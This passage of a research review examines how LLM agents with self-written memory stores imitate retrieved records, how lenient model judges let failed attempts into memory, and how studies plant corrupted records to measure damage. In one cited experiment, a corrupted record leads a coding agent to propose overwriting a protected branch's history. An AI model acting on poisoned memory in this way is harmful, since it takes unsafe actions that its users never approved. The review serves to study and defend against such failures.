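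The hospital and driving scores barely changed between versions. With a frozen store, the hospital agent's accuracy fell from 16.89% to 16.75% and the driving agent's success rate from 40.53% to 40.11%. The network agent's accuracy rose from 60.25% to 71.50%, so something about that experiment must have changed.

### Measuring the two similarities

For each task, Xiong and colleagues calculate input similarity, which compares the new task with the task in a retrieved record, and output similarity, which compares the agent's output with the output in that record. Each agent needs its own formulas because code, paths and labels are too different to compare in the same way.

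For the hospital agent, the input similarity is the cosine similarity between the new question and the closest of the four retrieved questions. For the output similarity, Xiong and colleagues ran a Python plagiarism detector on the agent's new code and the code in that closest record. This leaves out the other three records in the prompt, so the score could be low even if the agent copied its code from one of them.

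For the network agent, the input measure compares two inputs feature by feature. For a numerical feature, it divides the difference by the larger of the two values, so packet rates of 100 and 80 differ by 0.2. For a categorical feature, the difference is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. The measure then averages the differences over all features. The average is 0 for identical inputs, so it measures distance, and the plotted similarity presumably reverses it. The output similarity is the similarity between the embeddings of the two written answers. Two answers can score high on this measure and still disagree. For example, "DDoS-UDP Flood" means a flood of traffic from many machines and "DoS-UDP Flood" means a flood from one, but explanations of the two labels would share most of their words.

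For the driving agent, the output similarity is

exp(−γ‖v₁ − v₂‖²), with γ = 1,

where v₁ and v₂ are two paths and ‖v₁ − v₂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Identical paths score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Suppose a path consists of six positions, each with a sideways and a forward coordinate in metres. Two paths have the same forward coordinates, but one drifts sideways from the other, by 0.1 metres at the first position, 0.2 at the second and so on up to 0.6 at the sixth. The sum of squares is

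0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.91,

and the similarity is e^(−0.91), or about 0.40. If the drift were twice as large, the sum would be 3.64 and the similarity only 0.03.

The score therefore drops to almost zero over distances that hardly affect the success rate. If the agent's path ran a constant 2.4 metres to the side of the recorded one, the attempt would still count as a success, but the similarity would be about 10⁻¹⁵. An average similarity is also hard to interpret, because 0.4 could mean that every path was about as close to its record as in the example, or that 40% of the paths were near-exact copies and the rest were unrelated to their records.

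### What the curves show

Xiong and colleagues calculated the running averages of input similarity and output similarity after every task and plotted one against the other, giving a curve for each storage policy. Both averages were low when the driving agent's memory was frozen. When the agent added records to its store, output similarity rose along with input similarity. The curves looked similar for the other two agents, and for the driving agent with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

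The ACL version also reports a correlation coefficient, r, for each policy. Ida notes that r is low only with the frozen store and attributes this to the lack of close records, which leaves the agent to rely on its own reasoning. But a frozen store would probably produce a low r whatever the agent did. The closest record is about as far from a typical task at the end of the stream as at the start, whereas in a growing store it tends to get closer. The average input similarity therefore hardly changes with a frozen store, which leaves little variation for the output similarity to correlate with.

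Cumulative averages can also create a strong correlation where individual tasks show none. In this example with invented numbers, output similarity depends only on when a task arrives.

| Part of the stream | Input similarity | Output similarity |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 for half of the tasks, 0.7 for the others | 0.3 for all tasks |
| Second half | 0.7 for half of the tasks, 0.9 for the others | 0.5 for all tasks |

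Within each half of the stream, retrieving a more similar record makes no difference to the output. But the cumulative averages of input and output similarity move from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 along a nearly straight line. Anyone who saw only this curve would conclude that output similarity closely follows input similarity. Plotting one point per task, separately for each half, would reveal the mistake.

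Output similarity could rise over time without any copying because the retrieved records increasingly come from the agent itself. The driving agent's starting records contain the paths that human drivers took, and GPT-4o wrote the network agent's. As the stream goes on, the agent retrieves more records that it wrote itself. A model is likely to write similar code for similar questions whether or not its earlier code is in the prompt, so this change alone would raise output similarity. With a frozen store, output similarity would stay low, as it did for the driving agent.

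### Similar tasks have similar answers

Even a plot of individual tasks would not be enough to show copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers. For example, two cars that approach the same kind of bend at the same speed should take nearly the same path. If an agent planned both paths correctly without using its memory, the second would still resemble the record of the first.

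For RegAgent, this follows from the definition of the task. For any two inputs x and x′, the right answers satisfy

|w⊤x − w⊤x′| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

If w has length 2 and two inputs are 0.1 apart, their correct answers differ by at most 0.2. A program that computed its answers from w and never read a record would therefore still give answers close to those in correct records for nearby inputs.

RegAgent doesn't know w, so it depends on its records. It could repeat the number in the closest record, or it could estimate w from all six records and calculate the answer. Either method would give similar outputs for similar inputs. But if the closest record is 3 too high, an agent that repeats it will also be about 3 too high. An agent that estimates w from all six records will usually be off by less, because the other five reduce the error's effect.

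Under add-all, the hospital agent got only about 13% of its questions right, so most of the similarity there was between wrong outputs, and similarity between right answers can't fully explain it. But a model can make the same mistake twice without copying it. If it looks in the wrong table for a question about aspirin, it will probably look in the same wrong table for a question about ibuprofen.

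It is also unclear what the driving plot compares. In the main text of the May 2025 version, Xiong and colleagues measure output similarity against the retrieved record. In the appendix, they define it for the driving agent as the similarity between the predicted path and the ground-truth path, the one the human driver took. If the appendix is right, the vertical axis measures accuracy, and the plot is not evidence of copying.

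The study's other results suggest that the main text is right. The agent with a frozen store had low output similarity but succeeded more often than the add-all agent, 40.5% of the time against 32.5%. If output similarity measured accuracy, the frozen store should have scored higher on it. This isn't conclusive, because the similarity score is high only for near-exact matches, while the success rate counts outputs with much larger errors as successes. Ida also describes the vertical axis in the ACL version as the similarity between executions and treats r as the strength of imitation. If the comparison is with the retrieved record, the plot is relevant to copying, but similar right answers and a shared author could produce the same plot without copying.

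### Isolating the effect of a record

An experimenter can compare errors instead of outputs to rule out similar right answers as the reason new outputs resemble retrieved records. For RegAgent, the error in a record or a new output is its prediction minus the right answer for its own input. If new outputs tend to be too high after the agent retrieves records that are too high, and too low after it retrieves records that are too low, similar right answers cannot explain the pattern. The agent might still make the same errors on similar inputs without reading the records, so this test does not prove copying.

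Logs of past runs allow another test for copying. The hospital agent retrieves the four records closest to the question. The fourth and fifth closest will often be almost equally similar to the question, but only the fourth is in the prompt. If the agent ignored its records, its code would resemble the fourth and fifth about equally, but if it copied, similarity would drop much more from the fourth to the fifth than from the fifth to the sixth. With 2,392 questions, even a modest drop should be visible. However, this test measures copying only from the fourth record, and the agent may copy mostly from the closest.

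The most direct test is to keep the task fixed and swap the record. The experimenter picks two correct records, A and B, whose tasks are equally similar to the new one but whose solutions take different approaches. In the hospital setting, A's code might combine two tables and then filter the result, while B's goes through the patients one by one. The agent then attempts the same task several times with A in the prompt and several times with B. The table uses invented numbers to show what the average similarities might look like.

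| Record in the prompt | Similarity of the output to A | Similarity of the output to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 |

When record A is in the prompt, the output's similarity to A is 0.70. When the agent has never seen A, the similarity is still 0.55, because the task and the model are the same. Only the difference of 0.15 is due to the record. For record B, the difference is also 0.15 (0.65 − 0.50). Researchers who measured similarity only to the records the agent retrieved would find 0.70 and 0.65, and could mistake all of it for copying.

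Repeating the swap with pairs of records at several distances from the task would test the full claim of experience-following. If the claim holds, the effect should be largest for the closest pairs. If one record in each pair were wrong, counting failures in the same experiment would estimate a − b from the toy model of compounding.

In other experiments, Xiong and colleagues changed the content of records by replacing stored outputs with correct ones and by adding noise to the driving agent's starting store. The success rate changed in both cases. The content of its records therefore affects how well the driving agent does, which the correlation alone cannot establish. But these experiments measure success, not how closely the agent's output resembles the records it retrieves, so they can't distinguish an agent that imitates a bad example from one that is confused by it. Lee and colleagues'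 audit of individual failures comes closer to making this distinction, but it depends on the reasons the agent wrote down.

The evidence for experience-following is also limited because it comes from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which all date from 2024. A more capable model might copy less because it is better at detecting examples that don't fit, or more because it is better at inferring what an example is meant to demonstrate. The result of a swap test would therefore apply only to the model tested.

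### Similar tasks with dissimilar outputs

Agents do not follow every record closely, even when the tasks are alike. For example, "What was the patient's last heart rate?" and "What was the patient's highest heart rate?" differ by one word. An encoder will probably place them close together, but the right code for one is wrong for the other. Xiong and colleagues use the term misaligned experience replay when the retrieved task is similar to the new one but the outputs are not. They argue that such a record gives the agent little guidance, so it relies more on its own reasoning.

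Xiong and colleagues' evidence comes from a rule that deletes records according to how well the agent did when it used them. Once the hospital agent has retrieved a record at least five times, the rule averages the results of those tasks, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and deletes the record if the average is 0.7 or lower. For each task, the researchers took the retrieved record whose output was most like the agent's and checked whether the rule eventually deleted it. Deleted and surviving records had inputs about equally similar to the task's, but the deleted records' outputs were much less like the agent's. The patterns were similar for the driving and network agents.

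The rule could produce much of this difference. In these runs, the agent stored only results that matched the known answers, so an output unlike the stored one was more likely to be wrong. Wrong answers lower a record's average, and the rule deletes records with low averages. Suppose the agent gets one kind of question right half the time and another 90% of the time, whatever it retrieves. Records of the harder questions will average about 0.5 and the rule will delete most of them, while records of the easier ones will mostly survive. The agent's code for the harder questions will also vary more, so the deleted records will have lower output similarity, even though no record is worse than any other.

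The effect of deletion on the success rate is better evidence because the experimenter changes the store. Ida gives these percentages from the ACL version.

| Agent | No deletion | Deletion by past results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 38.67 | 42.06 | +3.39 |
| Driving | 51.00 | 51.81 | +0.81 |
| Network intrusion | 85.40 | 89.60 | +4.20 |
| RegAgent | 70.95 | 69.80 | −1.15 |

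The gains for the hospital and network agents suggest that some records hurt performance even though their answers had passed the check. The driving agent's gain was about 16 tasks out of 2,000, which could be chance, and RegAgent did slightly worse. Deleting one record also changes what the agent retrieves, and therefore stores, for the rest of the stream, so the totals do not show why the remaining records worked better.

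In the abstract of the ACL version, Xiong and colleagues define the problem more broadly, as seemingly correct executions that have "limited or even misleading value" as experiences. This includes records that the agent follows when it shouldn't. Suppose a question asks how many patients received a certain drug, and the agent's code counts hospital visits instead. If every patient came only once, the number is right, so the record can enter even a store that accepts only right answers. When a later question concerns patients who came back several times, the agent copies the method and gets the count wrong. A search for records with low output similarity would miss this one, because the two outputs are very similar.

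The remedy depends on whether the fault is in the record or in the search that retrieved it. Ida points out that the study doesn't separate the two, and that a better search might reduce misaligned replay. To tell them apart, an experimenter could rerun the failed task using the next closest record instead of the suspect one, then try the suspect record on tasks that match it more closely. The code that finds a patient's last heart rate would fail on a question about the highest reading but help with another question about the last one, so deleting it would remove a useful example. The code that counts visits, however, would give a wrong count of patients wherever the agent used it.

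## Comparing a self-written memory with an error-free one

Swapping one record shows how that record affects one task. Xiong and colleagues estimated how much all the errors in a store reduce performance over a whole stream by comparing their driving agent with an error-free variant, which retrieves the same past cases but sees correct outputs instead of the agent's own.

The agent first works through the stream as usual and stores its own paths. Suppose that on task 900, a left turn, it retrieves its record of task 350, an earlier left turn on which it planned a path that cuts the corner. The prompt in the ordinary run contains that path. The error-free run keeps the same description of task 350 but replaces the path with the one the human driver took. The experimenter makes this replacement for every task and subtracts the ordinary run's success rate from the error-free run's. The difference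 is an estimate of how much the stored errors lower the success rate.

Both runs use the same tasks and the same retrieved cases, so a stretch of hard tasks or a search that returns irrelevant cases lowers both scores. Measuring the gap between the scores therefore rules out two of the explanations for a falling score that a comparison with a memory-off run leaves open.

In the toy model of compounding, the agent errs on 0.2 + 0.5w of tasks with its own store and on 0.2 with a corrected one. The gap is 0.5w, or in general

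gap = (a − b)w,

where w is the wrong share of the store and a − b is the extra chance of failure from retrieving a wrong record. It is 10 points after 300 tasks and approaches 20.

A widening gap can thus mean that w is rising, meaning that errors are compounding, or that a − b is rising. In an agent that follows experience, a − b may rise because the closest record becomes more similar to the task as the store grows. If the agent imitates similar records more closely, each wrong one does more damage. An experimenter can separate the two causes by measuring how often the retrieved record is wrong and calculating the gap for only the tasks where it is wrong.

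The driving agent fell behind the error-free run almost at once under every policy that added records. The gap kept widening under add-all and when a lenient language-model evaluator selected the records to store. Under a strict evaluator, which accepted only paths close to the human driver's, the agent overtook the error-free run after about 2,000 tasks.

That is the very end of the stream, so the final lead was small. But Ida describes the study's performance curves as cumulative. If these curves are also cumulative, the agent must have been ahead on current tasks for some time before they crossed, to make up its early deficit.

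### Why correct records may not be the most useful

An agent can do better with its own selected, imperfect paths than with the human paths that the scorer treats as correct. Ida suggests that this is possible because the human path is only a reference and need not be the best one. But RegAgent, the synthetic agent that predicts a number, never did better than its error-free run. Its correct answers are exact, so any error in a record only makes the hidden weights harder to infer.

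A human path can also be perfect for its own case but a poor example for another. If the driver slowed for a pedestrian, the path is shorter than usual, and an agent that copies it on an empty road will fall behind. The agent's own path for the pedestrian case might be less accurate but closer to what most similar cases require.

How records are selected to stay in the store probably matters too. When Xiong and colleagues combined a strict evaluator with deletion based on past results, the agent overtook its error-free run after only about 1,000 tasks and finished further ahead. The surviving paths had proved useful as examples, while the error-free run replaces them with human paths that have not been tested in this way.

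The gap measures the harm from stored errors minus any advantage the agent's own outputs have as examples, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the errors are harmless.

### Four storage policies

Xiong and colleagues compared four policies on each of their three agents, starting from the same records. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks in the May 2025 version.

| Policy | Hospital queries | Driving | Intrusion detection |
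|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen store | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add-all | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Selective addition, lenient evaluator | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Selective addition, strict evaluator | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

With the frozen store, the hospital agent still sees four worked examples in every prompt, all from the 100 it started with, so this is not a run without memory. The losses under add-all show that the agents did worse with their own records than with the starting records alone, but they might still have done better than with no examples at all.

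The strict evaluator compares each output with the known answer. Xiong and colleagues use it to simulate a person who checks every result. Few deployed agents will have such a person, so the bottom row of the table is closer to the best a filter could do than to what a developer should expect.

The lenient evaluators don't need an answer key. For the hospital agent, the evaluator is the model's own signal that it has finished the task. For the driving agent, a model judges whether the path heads broadly towards the goal, stays on drivable ground and avoids collisions, and it is instructed to tolerate small deviations. For the network agent, a model judges whether the label is right.

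The final size of each store shows how many records these evaluators accepted. The lenient hospital store grew from 100 to 1,881 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,031 of the 1,781 new records must be wrong. The same calculation gives these minimum shares of wrong records for the other stores, assuming the starting records were right.

| Agent | Add-all | Lenient evaluator |
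|---|---|---|
| Hospital queries | 83% | 55% |
| Driving | 61% | 21% |
| Intrusion detection | 37% | 24% |

The hospital agent scored nearly twice as high with a store of mostly wrong records as it did with its frozen store. The several hundred correct records it added probably covered many more kinds of question than the original 100. The driving agent did worse than with its frozen store, even though its share of wrong records could have been much smaller than the hospital agent's. We therefore can't predict whether adding records will help from the share of wrong records alone, since the result also depends on how good the starting examples were and how much the new correct ones add.

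Policies are also hard to compare because replacing a lenient evaluator with a strict one changes which cases the agent retrieves, as well as reducing the number of wrong records it retrieves. The error-free variant corrects the stored paths but keeps the same cases. With correct paths, the driving agent did about equally well using the add-all store and the lenient store, although the add-all store held nearly 1,000 more records. This suggests that the extra cases helped little and that the quality of the stored paths explains most of the difference between the two policies.

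On intrusion detection, the agent got three fewer tasks right out of 1,200 with add-all, a difference well within what chance could produce. But in the study as revised for ACL, add-all lowered the network agent's score by 11.6 points. The revised study also splits the lenient evaluator into three, and Ida gives the scores.

| Agent | Frozen | Add-all | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini | Strict |
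|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital queries | 16.75 | 13.05 | 26.19 | 32.21 | 34.66 | 38.50 |
| Driving | 40.11 | 32.32 | 36.92 | 40.01 | 47.37 | 51.00 |
| Intrusion detection | 71.50 | 59.90 | 74.00 | 68.80 | 79.50 | 85.40 |
| RegAgent | 67.53 | 55.48 | 63.18 | 65.78 | 67.35 | 70.95 |

A stronger model was not always a better evaluator. The network agent did 5.2 points worse with GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator than with GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on 300 examples of right and wrong outputs made it the best of the three evaluators on every agent. Ida doubts that labelling 300 examples for each new kind of task would be cheap, especially where a right answer is hard to define.

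RegAgent's row is the most precise because its evaluators accept any prediction within a fixed distance of the right answer, with no model judging the records. The strict evaluator allows a distance of 1.0, and the three lenient ones allow 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. Loosening the limit from 1.0 to 1.2 removes the whole advantage over the frozen store.

### Deleting records by their past usefulness

An evaluator that checks a record only once, before it is stored, can fail to detect that the method gave the right answer by luck. Each later task that retrieves the record tests it again. Xiong and colleagues call these later results "free quality labels" in the abstract of the ACL version, but getting them takes no extra effort only if something already judges the agent's work.

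Let fᵢ be the number of tasks on which the agent has retrieved record i, and let uᵢ₁, uᵢ₂, … be the evaluator's scores for those tasks, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rule deletes the record if

fᵢ ≥ n and (uᵢ₁ + uᵢ₂ + … + uᵢfᵢ)/fᵢ ≤ β.

The minimum n, which is 5 for all three agents, protects a record from deletion after one or two unlucky tasks. The threshold β is 0.5 for the network agent. For the hospital agent, it is 0.7 with the strict evaluator and 0.3 with the lenient one. The driving agent's rule uses distances instead of a yes or no. It deletes a record if the paths planned with it average more than 5 from the human path, which is twice the limit for a success. These are the scores from May 2025.

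| Evaluator | Deletion by usefulness | Hospital queries | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | No | 31.35 | 37.04 | 60.67 |
| Lenient | Yes | 32.04 | 34.02 | 53.08 |
| Strict | No | 38.89 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
| Strict | Yes | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |

With the strict evaluator, deletion raised all three scores. With the lenient evaluator, it raised the hospital score slightly but lowered the other two, including a drop of 7.6 points on intrusion detection.

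To see how the same rule can do harm, suppose the evaluator accepts a share r of right answers and a share s of wrong ones. If the agent succeeds with probability p when it uses a certain record, the record's average score will be close to

rp + s(1 − p) = s + (r − s)p.

A perfect evaluator has r = 1 and s = 0, so the average is p itself. With r = 0.9 and s = 0.7, a good record with p = 0.8 averages 0.86 and a bad one with p = 0.2 averages 0.74. After five retrievals, chance can easily reverse a difference that small. If the evaluator accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, say with r = 0.7 and s = 0.9, the averages swap and the rule deletes the good record first.

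The size of the intrusion-detection store suggests that something like this happened. With the lenient evaluator, the store ended up with 1,115 records with deletion and 1,083 without it. The evaluator must have accepted more answers even though the agent was getting fewer right. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 34% of the final records were wrong, up from at least 24%. Ida raises the possibility of a loop in which outputs the evaluator favors enter the store, the agent imitates them, and the evaluator accepts the imitations. Deletion by usefulness would strengthen this loop, because it keeps the records whose imitations the evaluator favors most.

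Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records the agent rarely retrieves, regardless of their results. For the hospital agent, this rule removed any record that had gone unused for 200 tasks. With the strict evaluator, it cut the store from 1,012 records to 302 and left accuracy at 39.04%. Adding deletion by usefulness reduced the store to 248 records and raised accuracy to 42.88%. Add-all reached less than a third of that accuracy with almost ten times as many records.

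The study defines this combined rule inconsistently. The formula from May 2025 multiplies the two conditions, so it would delete only records that meet both. But the combined rule leaves smaller stores than either rule alone, which fits Ida's description that it deletes records that meet either condition.

### How failed attempts pass a realistic filter

Most agents that learn from their own work rely on a language model to judge it. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) checked how often such a judge is right in ReasoningBank, which writes a few short lessons after each attempt, successful or not, and labels them according to the judge's verdict. The agent worked on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites with a separate checker that determines whether each attempt succeeded.

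When the agent used Gemini 3 Flash on the shopping site, 52.9% of the attempts that the judge labelled successful had actually failed. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 59.5%. The table also covers the shop's administration panel and an online forum modelled on Reddit. The last two columns are calculated from Hajimiri and colleagues' counts. All figures are percentages.

| Tasks | Model | "Successes" that failed | "Failures" that succeeded | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts accepted |
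|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.9 | 40.7 | 55 | 48 |
| Shopping | GPT-5.4-mini | 59.5 | 18.4 | 55 | 29 |
| Forum | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2 | 25.3 | 54 | 15 |
| Forum | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 17.4 | 35 | 14 |
| Administration | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6 | 40.4 | 56 | 39 |
| Administration | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.1 | 25.2 | 52 | 25 |

With Gemini on the shopping site, the judge did little better than labeling attempts at random. Of the attempts it labeled successes, 47% were real successes, compared with 45% of all attempts. With GPT-5.4-mini, the judge rejected more of the failures, yet a larger share of its success labels was wrong, because the agent failed almost three quarters of the shopping tasks and there were many more failures to let through. The same filter will therefore leave a larger share of failures in a weaker agent's memory.

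Hajimiri and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge's limited input. The judge receives the agent's reasoning and final answer, and in some setups the last page, but none of the earlier pages. If the agent reports the total of a customer's orders, the judge cannot check whether the agent opened every page of the order history or made the number up. A more capable judge with the same input could not check this either. Giving the judge the full record of a ten-step task could take hundreds of thousands of tokens, which might cost more than the attempt.

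Testing a stored skill by running it can also let errors through. Agent Skill Induction, another method in the study, writes short Python functions and tries each one on a task before adding it to the library. If the function fails but the agent then solves the task without it, the function still passes. On the shopping site, the function failed immediately in 33% of the tests with Gemini and 72% with GPT-5.4-mini. More than half of those functions still entered the library.

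A wrong label does not always produce a wrong lesson. An agent can fail a task at the last step after doing everything else correctly, so a failure mislabeled as a success can still yield good advice, such as "sort by price before comparing products." But when the judge labels a success as a failure, the agent may store a warning against a method that worked.

The effect on task success is smaller than one might expect from the labels, and it doesn't rise and fall with the error rates. These are the success rates with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of ten steps per task.

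| Tasks | No memory | ReasoningBank | Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 45.81 | 45.45 | 41.18 |
| Forum | 45.28 | 39.93 | 47.48 |
| Administration | 48.72 | 48.90 | 47.43 |
| GitLab (software projects) | 27.22 | 22.96 | 24.44 |

ReasoningBank lost almost nothing on the shopping site, where the judge was least reliable, and 5.4 points on the forum, where the judge was most reliable. Part of the difference may have nothing to do with memory, because ReasoningBank ran on its own code, with different prompts and more randomness in the model's output. The agent did use its lessons, and with Gemini it referred to at least one in over 95% of tasks. Some of the harm came from irrelevant lessons. On a question about the five best-selling products, a lesson about handling ties distracted the agent, and it named the wrong products in fourth and fifth place.

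Agent Workflow Memory, which stores general procedures only from attempts that its judge accepts, runs on the same code as the agent without memory. On the shopping site, 49.5% of its procedures came from failed attempts, and it scored 4.6 points lower than the agent without memory. In administration, 42.1% came from failed attempts and it scored 1.3 points lower, while on the forum only 10.9% did and it scored 2.2 points higher. Its results were therefore worse where more of its procedures came from failed attempts. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that the smaller share on the forum may help explain the better result there. Three domains are too few to establish this, and the sites differ in many other ways.

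A variant with an error-free memory would be a better test. WebArena's checker could correctly label every past attempt as a success or failure, and the agent could then attempt the same tasks with the corrected labels in its memory.

Hajimiri and colleagues also compared the methods with an agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps. With Gemini, it averaged 44.78%, against 39.33% for ReasoningBank, and used fewer tokens. This shows that memory was a poor use of tokens on these tasks, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the shortfall came from wrong records.

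### Storing failures without a filter

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives agents streams of tasks with correct feedback on each result. One experiment deliberately removed the filter, so the agents stored failed attempts as well as successful ones. The table compares those runs with the main runs on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. ExpRAG retrieves similar past attempts and uses them as examples. ReMem also lets the agent prune and reorganize its memory while it works. The first row for each model averages six existing memory methods. All figures are success rates in per cent.

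| Model | Method | ALFWorld, main | ALFWorld, with failures | ScienceWorld, main | ScienceWorld, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six existing methods | 50.0 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ExpRAG | 74 | 76 | 46 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ReMem | 92 | 92 | 62 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Six existing methods | 25.8 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ExpRAG | 59 | 25 | 53 | 51 |
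| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReMem | 66 | 57 | 58 | 50 |

The existing methods' average scores fell in only one of the four comparisons, by 3.8 points, which does not support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that unfiltered failures clearly degrade these methods. The methods had little advantage to lose, since even in the main runs they scored about the same as the benchmark's plain baseline, History, which reached 50% on ALFWorld with Claude and 28% with Gemini.

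With Gemini on ALFWorld, ExpRAG scored 31 points above the baseline in the main run and 3 points below it once failures entered the store. With Claude, the same change made no real difference on ALFWorld but lowered the score by 19 points on ScienceWorld. Storing failures could do harm even though the agents knew from the feedback which attempts had failed. The agents may have imitated the failures, or the failures may have taken the place of successful attempts among the retrieved examples, as in StreamBench. The scores do not separate these two effects.

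Pruning protected ReMem with Claude, and its ScienceWorld score even rose by seven points. With Gemini, its score fell by nine points on ALFWorld and eight on ScienceWorld.

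## Planting wrong records and following their effects

The error-free variant corrects every stored output at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one wrong record. Logs of ordinary use cannot isolate it reliably either. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model search 100 real coding-agent sessions for cases in which the agent kept acting on an outdated fact. After checking the cited passages, they kept 40 candidate cases, which involved failed tasks, user corrections or unsafe changes. But such cases may come mostly from fast-changing projects, where tasks can be hard even with correct records.

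An experimenter can remove this doubt with a planted record, a wrong record put into the store to follow its effects. The experimenter runs the same tasks again with a correct record in its place. Because the experimenter decides which version the agent gets, any difference in results beyond chance must come from the record.

Planting wrong records lets researchers measure damage and spread. Damage is the increase in the chance that a task fails when the agent reads a planted record. Spread is the number of further wrong records that enter the store as a result. A record can do damage without spreading if a good judge rejects every failed attempt. If the agent copies a bad method that happens to give right answers, the error can spread for a while before it does any damage.

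### One wrong record in 150 coding cases

Peng and colleagues measured damage with 150 cases in which a coding agent plans from a task and a set of stored records. In their main example, a record lists whether a project branch is protected, meaning that nobody may overwrite its history. If the record wrongly lists the branch as unprotected, the agent proposes to overwrite the history when it should submit the change for review.

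The agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, must act in 125 of the cases and stop in the other 25. It attempted each case under three conditions, with the target record correct, corrupted or removed. The other records, the workspace, the task and the scoring stayed the same. A case counts as correct only if the agent reaches the required outcome without breaking a safety rule. All figures are percentages.

| Target record | Correct, all cases | Correct, cases that require an action | Unsafe, all cases |
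|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| Corrupted | 38.7 | 27.2 | 42.7 |
| Removed | 45.3 | 35.2 | 9.3 |

The error rate is 61.3% after a wrong record (a in the toy model of compounding) and 19.3% after a correct one (b). The difference a − b is 42 points, not far from the 50 points in the invented example.

Most of that loss comes from not having the right information. When Peng and colleagues removed the record, the error rate rose to 54.7%, which accounts for about 35 of the 42 points. The wrong record led to only ten more failures than no record, and that difference may partly be chance. It had a much clearer effect on how the agent failed. Without the record, the agent did something unsafe in 14 of its 82 failures. With the wrong record, it did so in 64 of 92.

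These cases involve a record that the agent needs. The average record in a working store matters less, so a wrong record chosen at random would probably do far less than 42 points of damage.

Peng and colleagues also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, resetting the conversation and the workspace between tasks and keeping only the store. With a correct record, the agent completed 91.7% of the last three tasks in each sequence. With a corrupted one, it completed 1.0%, or one task out of 96. These repeated failures came from a single record, so they do not show an error spreading. The agent without memory completed no tasks, so the sequences cannot show how much worse a wrong record is than none.

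### Missing and distorted facts in conversations

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that discusses text and images with a user over many sessions. The assistant writes each turn of the conversation into a record, merges some records with earlier ones, and answers questions from its memory at the end. The experiment uses dialogues rather than task streams. It can measure how long an error survives and how much damage it does, but it cannot detect compounding because the answers never enter the memory.

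In one conversation, the user learns that placing a warehouse near airports and bonded zones can cut lead time by 20–40%. Jiang and colleagues planted an omission by replacing the figure in the record with "a significant amount". A distortion would replace it with a plausible wrong figure.

Every planted error of this kind has a control. The researchers take the same records and reverse the order of the sentences without changing any facts. They then replay the rest of the conversation with each version and ask the same questions. This matters because any change in the text, even a harmless one, can alter what the model writes later. For the set Q of questions that the assistant answered correctly before the edit, the damage is

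(1/|Q|) Σ [c(control) − c(error)],

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the results for the two most common types of error.

| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control | Damage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, all cases | 130 | 28% | 3% | +25 |
| Omission, no other evidence | 49 | 61% | 2% | +59 |
| Omission, other evidence available | 81 | 9% | 4% | +5 |
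| Distortion, all cases | 133 | 45% | 2% | +43 |
| Distortion, no other evidence | 75 | 71% | 3% | +68 |
| Distortion, other evidence available | 58 | 12% | 2% | +10 |

Distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and in 97% of the resulting wrong answers the assistant quoted the planted record as its evidence. A user who asked for the source would have seen a record that supported the answer.

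Distortions appear much more harmful than omissions, partly because other records or images still supported the right answer in only 44% of the distortions, compared with 62% of the omissions. If that share were 50% in both groups, the damage would be about 39 points for distortions and 32 for omissions. As in the coding cases, much of the harm from a wrong record comes from the right one being missing.

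The contrast between 68 points and 10 exaggerates how well other evidence protects the assistant, because Jiang and colleagues sorted the cases by a trial answer. They put the edited records among the others that the search returned, asked the question, and counted the fact as supported elsewhere if the assistant still got it right. If another record contained the true figure but the assistant followed the planted one, the case went into the group with no other evidence and added a failure there. Searching the store for the true fact before asking the question would avoid this.

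Two further tests changed only the search results, not the records. In the first, the researchers pushed the correct records out of the results, and the assistant got 45% of 289 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. That equals the failure rate after a distortion, although the questions were different and this test had no control. In the second, the researchers left the correct records in place and moved two irrelevant records to the top. The assistant got 8% of the questions wrong whether or not those records closely resembled the question, so these errors are not evidence of damage from misleading records. At this small scale, irrelevant records did harm only when they displaced the record the assistant needed.

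Jiang and colleagues also checked individual failures by undoing the planted error. Across all the error types they tested, 267 answers became wrong. When they restored the original fact and asked again, 209 of these became right. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred under the control, and three stayed wrong. Blaming the planted error for every failure would therefore have been a mistake in about a fifth of cases.

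### Stores with many false records

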